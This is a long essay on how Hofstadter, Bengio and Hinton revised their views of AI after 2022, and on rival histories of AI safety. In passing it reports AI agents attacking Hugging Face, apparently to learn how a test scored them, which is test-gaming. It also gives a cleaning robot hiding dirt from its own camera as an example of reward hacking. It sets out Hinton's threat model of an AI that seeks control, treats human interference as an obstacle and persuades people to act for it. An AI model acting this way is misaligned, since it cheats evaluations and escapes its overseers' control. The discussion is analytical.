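An audience member asked Hofstadter how language models had affected his view of human thought. He said he was "completely surprised" that they are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction only. A language model turns the words it receives into lists of numbers and sends these up through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layers below it. Nothing comes back down while the network is choosing its next word. In a brain, a great many connections run backwards, so activity can circulate. Hofstadter would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network. It made no sense to him, he said, "but that just shows that I'm naive".

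Hofstadter's surprise goes back to the central idea of his books, which he explained to Kim through the logician Kurt Gödel. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to base all of mathematics on logic in *Principia Mathematica*. Russell knew that the set of all sets that don't contain themselves leads to a paradox, so he wrote rules that barred anything in the system from referring to itself.

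Gödel found a way round them about twenty years later. He gave every formula a number, and this allowed a statement about numbers to double as a statement about formulas. Then he constructed a formula that says, in effect:

There is no proof in this system of formula number *g*.

The formula's own number is *g*, so it refers to itself. It doesn't break Russell's rules, because at the first level it is only about numbers.

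Hofstadter's strange loop, in which a brain's picture of the world includes the brain itself, has the same two levels. Peter Coy (2026), in *The Book That Changed How We Think About Thinking*, recalls that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* also illustrates the loop with M. C. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other. A network in which signals enter at the bottom, leave at the top and never return seems to have no room for such a loop.

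The usual reply is that in a working language model the signal does return. The network produces one word, or part of a word, at a time. The software adds it to the text and feeds the whole text through again:

next word = *f*(every word so far)

Here *f* is the one-way network, which stays the same on every pass. The example is the false proof that Hofstadter had seen. The table shows how a network could get the answer right. To keep the table short, each pass adds a whole step instead of a single word.

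| Pass | Text that goes in | Text that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is 3*n* + 1 odd for every whole number *n*? | Try *n* = 1. |
| 2 | The question and the first step | 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. |
| 3 | The question and the first two steps | 4 is even. |
| 4 | The question and all three steps | So the answer is no. |

Signals go one way within each pass, but the result of each pass helps to determine the next. Each pass does a fixed amount of work, but the network can run as many passes as it needs, which allows longer chains of reasoning. If the model had to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", it would have to do all the reasoning in the first pass. Recent models use this loop when they write out long workings before they answer.

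The path back is narrow. If a model has a vocabulary of 65,536 words and word-parts, each choice carries at most

log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits

of information from one pass to the next. The network can also reuse the numbers it worked out for earlier words, which hold vastly more, but it can't go back and revise them. In a brain, activity in one region can change activity in another before the person has said anything.

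The processing in a language model runs in a loop, but that doesn't make it a *strange* loop. Nothing in the table is about the network. A thermostat also responds to the results of its own actions, but that kind of feedback is not what Hofstadter meant by a self.

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) dismisses the feeding of a model's output back into it as "just dynamical feedback". As a young man he learned from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. But engineers have now built systems that he thinks outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and they never needed to build in self-reference. The models can talk about themselves for the same reason they can talk about Pokémon or plate tectonics. Aaronson compares them to ordinary computers, which can run a program on its own code although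 nobody had to add that ability. He now places the idea that self-reference is the secret of intelligence alongside geocentrism, among the most important wrong ideas in history. But he allows that Hofstadter could still be right that self-reference has something to do with consciousness.

One of Aaronson's readers replied that Hofstadter had used self-reference to explain consciousness and never meant it to explain intelligence. This is a fair defence of the books, but it works less well for the podcast, because Hofstadter told Kim he was surprised that deep *thinking* could come out of a one-way network.

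Another reader thought that models might have some ability to examine themselves. One model had slipped a Russian word into an answer, and when the reader asked why, it replied that multilingual models do this when two words are very close together in their internal representation. The reader asked how this differs from a person blaming a Freudian slip. Both explanations could come from general knowledge about slips rather than from introspection. If so, the model has a theory of things like itself, which is part of what Hofstadter's loop requires, but it may be unable to tell whether the theory is true of itself.

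Loops closer to the kind Hofstadter describes may exist outside the network. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines agentic harnesses, the software that lets a language model use tools and carry out long tasks. An agent running in one can read the material it consists of, and what it reads can shape its edits to files and shared settings that other agents then read. The paper calls these harnesses "Hofstadter-like strange loops" but avoids words that would suggest an inner life. The description fits them better than it fits the table above, since the information that returns to the agent is partly about the agent itself. Whether the agent has an inner life is a separate question, and Hofstadter's theory doesn't give outsiders an easy way to answer it.

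Hofstadter has not given up the theory. In June 2025 he told Horgan that *I Am a Strange Loop* contains the essence of an explanation of consciousness. But he no longer believes that a machine would need something close to the brain's complexity before it could think. He said as much to Kim when he wondered whether the mind was less mysterious and less "impenetrably complex" than he had imagined when he wrote his books.

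### The column and the Atlantic article

The podcast got little attention until readers on the forum LessWrong and writers of AI newsletters noticed it. One newsletter headline startled David Brooks, the New York Times columnist, who had taken comfort from Hofstadter's 2018 attack on Google Translate. He called Hofstadter and published a column about their conversation, *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, on 13 July 2023. Hofstadter told him that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could" and that he felt jittery almost every moment of the day.

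He also gave David Brooks a clearer argument than he had given Kim. Intelligence, he said, means finding the essence of a situation, and people mostly do this by analogy. For example, if a columnist learns that you didn't read his column and says he never wanted you to, you think of sour grapes. You have ignored nearly everything about the conversation and matched what was left to a category you already had. Hofstadter said that AI had not been able to do this reliably two years earlier but was now doing it all the time, and he asked how anyone could say that it wasn't thinking.

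Hofstadter's claim that language models make analogies all the time meant more coming from him than it would have from most people, because analogy was the core of his own theory of thought. He and Melanie Mitchell had built Copycat's concepts by hand, whereas language models had learned a much wider ability from text, without anyone designing a concept of sour grapes. But his claim is an expert's impression, and neither the podcast nor the column contains a test of that ability.

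Hofstadter told David Brooks that consciousness comes in degrees, with a bee having a little, a dog more, an infant more still and an adult the most. "We're going to have to grant it some degree of consciousness," he said of AI, and some degree of aliveness too. The concession is smaller than it sounds, because a machine with only as much consciousness as a bee would count as having some degree of it.

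David Brooks replied that chatbots piggyback on human thought. He argued that people learn from hard and joyful experience, that some of what they learn gets into language, and that the machine puts that language together without having lived any of it. He also cited Jaron Lanier's view that AI is a new form of social collaboration, not a new mind. David Brooks's argument resembles the best answer to EMI, that the feeling in its mazurka was Chopin's own. It explains where a system got its material, but not how the system can apply that material to a situation nobody has written about. He seems to have felt this himself, because he ended by saying that he still thought he believed in the limits of AI, but "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

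He had been persuaded partly because the speaker was Hofstadter. He normally discounted technology executives' predictions of human-level AI because he thought that they, unlike Hofstadter, didn't know how deep the mind was. A conclusion does deserve some extra weight when the person reporting it hates it. But Hofstadter's knowledge of the mind had also led him to expect human-level AI to take centuries, so that knowledge can't add much weight to his new dates.

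A few days before the column, Hofstadter published an article in The Atlantic that seems sharply at odds with it. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), the article examines a GPT-4 text meant to explain, from his point of view, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom".

The real story, which Hofstadter had just told Kim, is full of accidents. As an unhappy physics student he picked up a book on logic in a shop, and it revived an old passion. He wrote a friend a 32-page letter, then a draft called "Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain". He typed the word "fugue" above one of the dialogues, more or less for fun, and this gave him the idea of building dialogues the way Bach built music. He added Escher because his father asked why there weren't more pictures. Nobody could work this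 out from the finished book. A human ghostwriter who didn't know the story would also have to invent one, but would know it was invented.

Hofstadter was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, wanted to let opaque systems that had never had "a single experience in the real world outside of text" do intellectual work for them. He warned that treating these systems as reliable authorities would undermine the nature of truth on which human society rests. In *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*, the blogger kwnorton quotes Hofstadter as calling the models "repellent and threatening to humanity" in the same article, partly because they were filling the world with fakery.

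The article and the podcast conflict in places. In The Atlantic he describes a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed", but he had told Kim that today's systems differ from his random-sentence program because their words are not random. His larger views are compatible, since he thought the models were untrustworthy now and might be overwhelming later. But people who trust a chatbot too much are in danger because it is worse than they think, while the threat of being eclipsed depends on machines becoming better than we are. To take both dangers seriously, his readers would have to be suspicious of the machines' abilities and in awe of them at the same time.

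### Later statements, 2025–2026

Over a year or two, Hofstadter received dozens of emails from strangers who had become convinced that their chatbots were conscious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, reprinted one of Hofstadter's replies in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* and described it as compassionate but sceptical. The emails were strikingly alike, treated recursion as "some kind of holy grail" and were full of excited phrases that language models had produced. Recursion, in which a process refers back to itself, is one of the main subjects of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but Hofstadter didn't believe the chatbots' versions of the idea.

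Hofstadter was still alarmed in June 2025. When Horgan asked whether ChatGPT still scared the daylights out of him, he said yes, and that all of today's AI now did. He compared humanity to a driver who runs into a fog bank and, as the fog thickens, presses harder on the accelerator and shouts "Wheee! This is fun!"

Horgan then asked about the singularity, which Hofstadter had doubted for decades. "To my mind, it's very possible," he answered. He wasn't sure, but thought people might design their own evolutionary successors and end up like cockroaches or amoebas. He couldn't give a time frame, but hinted at one by wondering whether to change the title of his 1993 essay again, to "Who will be we, in 2033?" He also told Horgan that he increasingly thinks of himself as an artist and that cognitive science is now only a small part of what he does. Most current AI systems came out after he had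 turned mainly to other things, which matters when people quote him as an authority on them.

In May 2026 Hofstadter published a short paper, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A*. kwnorton, who writes with the help of AI, quotes the paper at length. In it, Hofstadter repeats the argument he made to Kim and sums it up as "Meaning is as meaning does." He argues that when words behave as the things themselves do, they refer to those things, and thinking is going on behind them. He now writes that where there is thinking, there is consciousness and a "genuine, full-fledged 'I'".

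This is stronger than his 2023 claim that thinking implies some degree of consciousness. His evidence is mixed. One model gave sensible instructions for stacking a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail, which struck him as a stunning match with the way the world works. But it added that the upright nail's sharp tip would keep the nail from rolling off. Mitchell gave another model a similar puzzle with a marshmallow, some pudding, a toothpick and a full glass of water, and its answer put the glass on top of the marshmallow. Blunders like these made him doubt again whether the models have concepts at all, and he admits that "having this doubt is a huge relief to me".

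Hofstadter had felt the same relief in 2018, when Google Translate mistranslated a passage about his and her towels, but this time the relief didn't settle the matter for him. He concedes, to his "enormous dismay and shock", that language models already do something rather like passing the Turing test much of the time. He says they lack a lifetime of experience and a memory of particular events, and have little model of themselves, but adds, "just you wait!"

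He also proposes a test: when a future machine's use of the word "I" rings true to us, there will be a real "I" inside it. This is a strange test for him to choose, because the people who emailed him would say that their chatbots had passed, and he told them, in effect, that they were mistaken. A language model learns to use "I" from billions of sentences by people who have selves, so it could sound right long before it had a self, if it ever got one. His older requirement, that a system must know its own habits and weaknesses, was harder to apply but also harder to fake.

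He fearfully suspects that machines will pass "fairly soon", perhaps even by 2033. His forecasts since 2022 have been:

| When | What he was forecasting | His date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A network that knows itself as we do | At least decades away, perhaps more |
| June 2023 | Machines eclipsing humanity | Five years, twenty years or "no idea" |
| June 2025 | The singularity | No time frame, but perhaps 2033 for the essay's title |
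| May 2026 | A real "I" in a machine | Fairly soon, perhaps by 2033 |

These forecasts are of different events, and the first and last are the closest to each other. They suggest that his dates moved sharply between 2022 and 2023 and have hardly moved since. The year 2033 falls between the five and twenty years he mentioned to Kim. He changed his timeline over roughly the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and the much more capable systems of the next three years did not lead him to shorten it or make him less worried.

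### What he leaves out

Hofstadter has never explained how machines would destroy us. Bostrom and Russell describe mechanisms, so critics can say which step fails. Hofstadter told Kim only that destruction was conceivable, which leaves critics little to dispute. He also didn't say what, if anything, the machines would want.

The outcome Hofstadter talks about most is that humans become like cockroaches compared with machines. He doesn't need to explain how machines would harm us, because he thinks this would be true once they understood everything better than we do, however kindly they treated us. But this is a judgment about what would be lost, and people who value other things may not share it. The young engineers at Google had looked forward to much the same future. An argument about extinction is more likely to persuade them, but Hofstadter has left that argument to others.

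Hofstadter also does not say what anyone should do. His story of the driver in the fog implies that we should slow the development of AI, but he didn't tell Horgan who should do it or how, and in the same answer he called AI's momentum unstoppable. When Horgan asked him to describe his utopia, he wished for a far stronger United Nations for the sake of peace, and did not connect it with AI. The Atlantic article comes closest to practical advice, implying that people should keep writing and thinking for themselves.

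Kim asked Hofstadter whether anything in history had terrified a lot of smart people in the same way, and he answered at once, "Fire." When she asked what we could learn from that, he said he didn't know, then suggested caution, and then said we might already have set the forest on fire.

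## Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as comparisons

Hofstadter did not work on deep learning, so his shock in 2023 might mean only that he had not been following it closely. That explanation does not fit Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto or Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who both said in the spring of 2023 that they had changed their minds about AI. With Yann LeCun, they had kept working on neural networks through the decades when most AI researchers thought them useless, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize.

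Bengio and Hinton had started from the opposite view of the mind to Hofstadter's. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay posted in August 2023, Bengio recalls working on the hypothesis that a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as they do in physics. Hofstadter dreaded that this might be true. GPT-4 therefore undermined Hofstadter's view of the mind and supported the one Bengio already held, but it still alarmed Bengio.

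### What they told Martin Ford in 2018

Ford interviewed both men in 2018 and let them revise the edited text, so the book contains their considered views. Bengio would not give a date for human-level AI. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said, adding only that it would not happen in the next few years. He borrowed an image from LeCun, in which researchers near the top of one hill begin to see others behind it, and nobody can tell how many. He thought that machines still lacked a grasp of cause and effect, and that a computer would struggle to learn what words mean just by reading a lot of text. But he expected new neural network designs to provide these abilities.

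Ford also asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings of a superintelligent machine that keeps improving itself. Bengio was not concerned. He said such scenarios did not fit the way people were building AI, and he considered them science fiction, though he said things might be different in a few decades. He was happy for some people to study the question, but he wanted the debate to focus on nearer dangers, such as killer robots and the use of AI to manipulate voters.

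When Ford asked about a machine that could hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person, Hinton saw a reasonable chance of one in "somewhere between 10 and 100 years". He thought it would be quite a long time before machines could reason as well as people. He did not expect a single general-purpose machine like the android in *Star Trek*, because he thought AI systems would be far better than people at some things and still worse at others.

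Hinton told Ford that nuclear war was a much bigger threat to human existence than AI, and so was a graduate student with a grudge making a deadly, highly contagious virus. He said people should worry about those threats instead of ultra-intelligent systems.

These opinions were common among AI researchers at the time. In *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, accepted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and thought many of the disagreements were about timescale.

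The speed of progress had already surprised some of these people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Bengio's group was getting similar results that year, and he told Ford that a year earlier he would have said it could not be done that soon. He did not conclude that his other expectations might be as wrong. Hofstadter had reacted to computer chess and Go in much the same way.

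### Why Bengio changed his mind

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how often it did well. He had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked ingredients for slow, deliberate reasoning. GPT-4 was visibly better at it, and he thought its makers had probably made no fundamental changes and just used more computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

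Counting from the date of the essay, that range runs from August 2028 to August 2043. If he divided the remaining 10 percent evenly, he saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive before August 2028 and a 5 percent chance that it would not have arrived by August 2043.

Bengio gave his older estimate only in hindsight, and not always in the same form. In 2023 he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he and most of his colleagues had expected human-level intelligence "maybe in 50 years". In 2018 he had told Martin Ford that nobody had a clue when it would arrive, and had ruled out only the next few years. His new range starts in 2028, ten years after the Ford interviews, so it does not contradict what he said then.

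On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

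Part of the danger he described was misuse. Language models had absorbed a great deal about people and society, and someone with bad intentions could cheaply adapt a harmless one with little data. Programs such as AutoGPT could already turn a chatbot into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. When he began to read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable.

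Bengio had known the argument for AI risk for years. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out, and understood it intellectually without, as he put it, digesting what it meant for his own career. He gives several reasons for setting the risk aside. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arose. He also assumed that human-level AI would look quite different from existing systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet. Brooks could give that last reason today, but it holds only if human-level AI is far off and will differ in kind from existing systems, and by 2023 Bengio doubted both.

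He also gives a psychological reason. Researchers want to believe that they are good people doing useful work, so they find it painful to think that the work may be destructive, and they ignore the possibility or look for comforting arguments. In the radio interview, he called these reactions "natural defenses". He says that thinking about his grandson, then 20 months old, made him unable to ignore the possibility of catastrophe.

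This explains how an expert could know an argument for years without acting on it, but it cannot show whether the argument is right. Brooks's and Hofstadter's remarks about Kurzweil's fear of death had the same limit. Bengio is fairer than either, because he admits that his new opinions may be biased too. He also asks researchers not to ridicule others' views as science fiction, and points out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction. He does not mention that he had used the phrase himself when talking to Ford.

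Some of the change was in how Bengio thought people should treat an uncertain danger. His example is a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio concludes that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but decision-makers should act on a serious possibility. Someone could accept this and still think the danger is far off. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio makes the same point about even a small probability of catastrophe, and says he would really like somebody to convince him that we need not worry.

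The press made both men sound more distressed than they were. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never used that word. He did tell TIME that it was like hearing, after a lifetime of thinking you had acted well, that you had been building a bomb. Fortune (2023) repeated a report that Hinton regretted his life's work, but Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him at length for The New Yorker later that year, said Hinton did not.

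### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than us. He thought they were already very close.

His main reason was a difference between digital networks and brains. A network stores what it has learned in the weights on its connections. Engineers can run thousands of copies of the same network and show each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to do better on its own data, and then every copy makes the average of all those changes. In its simplest form, with *n* copies:

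new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / *n*

The copies are now identical again, and each has learned from the data given to all the others. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

Two brains can't do this because no two are wired alike. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he tells Rothman that a list of the connection strengths in Rothman's brain would be no use to him. People have to put what they know into words, which is slow. Bengio, who credits Hinton's talk at Cambridge that May for the argument, gives the rate of speech as 39 bits a second. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits:

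| Channel | Speed | Time to send 16 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 bits a second | About 13,000 years |
| A fast data-centre link | 100 billion bits a second | 160 seconds |

The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the bits in a network's weights matter very little, and a short sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows a lot. But even if only one bit in a million counted, the link would still be more than 2,000 times faster than speech.

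The argument explains very well how a chatbot can know more than any one person, but it doesn't show that a chatbot reasons better than a person. It also applies mainly to training, since companies normally fix a model's weights before releasing it.

Hinton already had most of the argument in 2018. He told Ford that one person could not use another's connection strengths, and he predicted that advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, because a community can learn from far more data than an individual. But he expected those systems to teach one another by example, as people do. According to MIT Sloan's account of a May 2023 talk, he had also long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. On that view, fast copying would have produced only a machine that knew a great deal but was still inferior to the brain. ChatGPT and its successors gave him evidence that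 the models being copied might be as good as people.

Unlike Hofstadter, Hinton explained how such machines might do harm. An effective system has to be able to set itself smaller goals on the way to a larger one, just as someone who wants to fly home first has to get to an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a clever system would soon try to get more of it and would treat human interference as an obstacle. Like Vinge, Hinton did not think isolating the system would help, because it could persuade people to act for it.

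Critics can dispute Hinton's step from having goals to seeking control in general. His example of a machine with goals is a chess program, which tries to win although it has no ego, but a chess program never seeks power beyond the board. Systems that act on the internet have more opportunity to do so. The agents' attack on Hugging Face, apparently made to learn how a test was scoring them, looks like a small example of what he meant.

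Hinton had no solution. He told Rothman that with climate change, people know they must stop burning carbon or find a way to remove it from the air, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI. He thought competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping its development. Bengio was more hopeful, and wanted expert bodies to regulate AI and countries to make agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

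### What each man had rejected

| | Bengio, 2018 | Bengio, 2023 | Hinton, 2018 | Hinton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is human-level AI possible? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not as one general-purpose machine | Yes |
| When? | "No clue", but not in the next few years | 5 to 20 years | 10 to 100 years for a two-hour conversation | Perhaps 20 years, perhaps five |
| How dangerous is it? | Not a concern | Possibly catastrophic | Much less than nuclear war or an engineered virus | An existential threat |

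Hinton's 2023 forecast comes from The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023). He had mainly rejected an early date. Rothman reports that Hinton used to think the present level of AI was perhaps a hundred years away and saw no point in worrying yet. A hundred years is the far end of the range he gave Ford, so his earlier view, like Bengio's, sounds more relaxed in hindsight than it did in 2018. In the Ford interview, he ranked AI's threat to humanity below two others but did not deny that AI could pose one, so he may still have taken it seriously.

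Bengio's earlier dismissal is much easier to document. He rejected both the danger and the intelligence explosion, but later reversed himself on both. The newsletter Obsolete quotes an article in which he suggests that human-level systems could improve themselves and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species. So he changed his mind about part of the singularity idea itself. The evidence that Hinton did so is weaker, because his argument about copies doesn't require a machine to redesign itself.

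In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun, the three Turing Award winners, had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). Yet LeCun was not alarmed, and Lambert reported in the New Statesman that LeCun expected AI to bring positive change. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, an expert could shorten his forecast without becoming alarmed. Hinton and Bengio were alarmed because they also believed that nobody knew how to control such machines.

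Hofstadter was therefore not alone in changing his mind in 2023. He, Hinton and Bengio were all alarmed by the same few programs within about six months, and all three mentioned five years and twenty. Their estimates were not independent, since Bengio had learned from Hinton, and the numbers may reflect how people express deep uncertainty more than anything about AI. Hinton's view of thinking is also close to Hofstadter's. Hinton told Rothman that a writer choosing the next word is drawing analogies with almost everything the writer has ever learned. He had spent his career trying to get machines to think this way, and he was upset by how soon they might do it better than people.

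### After 2023

Both men stayed worried. Galchen's *Are We Doomed?* (2024) reports that in January 2024 Hinton cheerfully told a class at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly, because he would die "before the end". Bengio gave a talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), at the TED conference in April 2025, and Nature's *It keeps me awake at night* says he has turned his attention to the risks of advanced AI. In October 2026 the start of Bengio's 5-to-20-year range was still almost two years away. Both that range and the one Hinton gave Ford begin in 2028.

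## What these changes show about the origins of AI safety

Bengio and Hinton had spent their careers in mainstream computer science when they began to warn about AI. But the open letter that Bengio signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, which some critics trace to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.

AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, therefore has two rival histories. The mainstream one begins with the mathematicians who founded computing, and the transhumanist one begins with people who looked forward to the singularity. One way to test both is to look at where scientists who changed their minds got their new opinions.

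### The mainstream history

*TASRA* (2023), a paper that classifies the ways AI could harm society, begins its history of AI safety with the dangerous machines that Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek imagined in fiction in 1863 and 1920. Alan Turing warned of the danger in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might not be what people wanted. I. J. Good then added that a machine able to improve itself could get out of control.

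These names show that a person can have this worry without being a transhumanist. But the next name after Good on the paper's list dates from 2001, about thirty-five years later, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom come soon afterwards. Moravec's *Mind Children*, Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's first forecast of human-level AI by 2029 all appeared in between. Wiener had the idea early but did not start a field. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes him and Yudkowsky as pioneers whose warnings got little attention from researchers.

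*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead, and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into technical work. The paper set out five problems, which a cleaning robot can illustrate:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers its own camera so that it sees no dirt.
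- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to check every room.
- **Safe exploration:** it should not find out by experiment what a wet mop does to an electric socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned in an office and now has to work in a factory.

All five of these problems can arise without a singularity, or even a very clever machine, so a researcher can work on them without sharing any of Yudkowsky's beliefs about the future.

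### The transhumanist history

The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are the best-known defenders of the transhumanist history of AI safety. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the group and describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. Rationalism, a movement for clearer reasoning, grew out of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, and its followers give priority to the enormous number of people who may live in the far future.

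According to Torres, people in these movements wanted human-level AI because it would bring them immortality, abundance and the settlement of space. As it seemed to get closer, some of them began to fear that it would kill everyone instead, and longtermists pioneered AI safety to prevent this. Torres explains their priorities with a number from Bostrom, who thinks the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save an average of

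10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

which is more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. Torres objects that anyone who accepts this kind of sum can justify neglecting or harming the people who exist now.

Torres and Gebru also object to the goal of human-level AI itself. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, says that the goal is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, classism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among those pursuing it. The link is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses this history to explain why, in its view, the field does not treat racism as a catastrophe worth preventing.

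But we can't learn from Huxley's opinions whether a machine can be controlled. Torres and Gebru also make an argument that doesn't depend on the history of transhumanism. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they write that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but cannot properly test an undefined system such as human-level AI. An engineer knows what loads a bridge must carry, but nobody has a similar list of requirements for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

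Years before, Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, had found a religious pattern in popular books on robotics. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, hope for a heavenly new one, and a transformation that gives people purified bodies to live in it. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people are alienated by slow, forgetful brains that die. The new world is virtual, and people enter it by uploading their minds. Brooks had also compared such beliefs to religion, mostly to tease Kurzweil, but Geraci thought Moravec and Kurzweil were honest about their spiritual claims and that commentators missed this.

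Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, studied how far the ideas had spread. In a survey that robotics websites promoted, 30 percent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old university, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. The survey probably attracted hobbyists who already liked the subject, so the visit is better evidence about working roboticists. It suggests that most of them worked without thinking about the singularity. Geraci also compared the West with Japan, where Shinto allows objects to have a sacred spirit and people have welcomed robots without expecting them to end the world.

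Geraci's article is about promises of salvation and contains very little about how anyone might control a dangerous machine. Torres extends the comparison to the warnings, saying in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* that the singularity echoes the Rapture and that visions of an AI apocalypse echo the final judgment. The resemblance is striking, but it can't show that the warnings are false, because an astronomer who discovered a large asteroid on its way to Earth would also be predicting the end of the world.

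Torres also changed their mind about these ideas. They grew up in an evangelical family, lost that faith, became a transhumanist, and in the early 2010s wrote about the future alongside some of the movement's biggest names. Torres now calls themself an "ardent apostate". This history makes Torres well informed about these movements, though people who have left a movement are not always fair to it.

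Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label groups AI safety advocates with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of the advocates think it could kill everyone. Brennan accepts that the groups share many views, and compares them to rival kinds of Lutherans.

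Another problem is that Torres dates longtermism to the early 2010s, but the Singularity Institute had already begun working on how to give machines humane values by about 2003. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) says that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy coined the name "AI Safety" in 2010. Torres could reply that longtermism existed before it had a name, since Bostrom was writing about vast numbers of future people in 2003. Still, the dates make singularitarians more likely founders of the organised field than longtermists.

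Part of the disagreement is over what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This definition includes work on bias and privacy, which safety researchers have often treated as a separate subject, and it gives the field more ancestors than either history allows. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field partly to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, as well as to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Joseph Weizenbaum, who attacked Moravec's values and wrote a book on what computers should not do, would also count as an ancestor. The singularitarians have a strong claim to have been the first to organise research on controlling superhuman machines, which is a much smaller subject.

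### Where the arguments came from

People can adopt someone's argument, pick up an opinion from someone they know, or believe something because a person they respect does. The arguments for an idea can therefore have quite different origins from the social movement around it.

The arguments for AI risk belong to both the mainstream and the singularitarian histories. Russell's warning about a machine that pursues a badly chosen objective is a more precise version of Wiener's. Good, a mainstream mathematician, described the intelligence explosion, and Vinge built the singularity on it, so singularitarians who worry about runaway machines rely on Good's argument.

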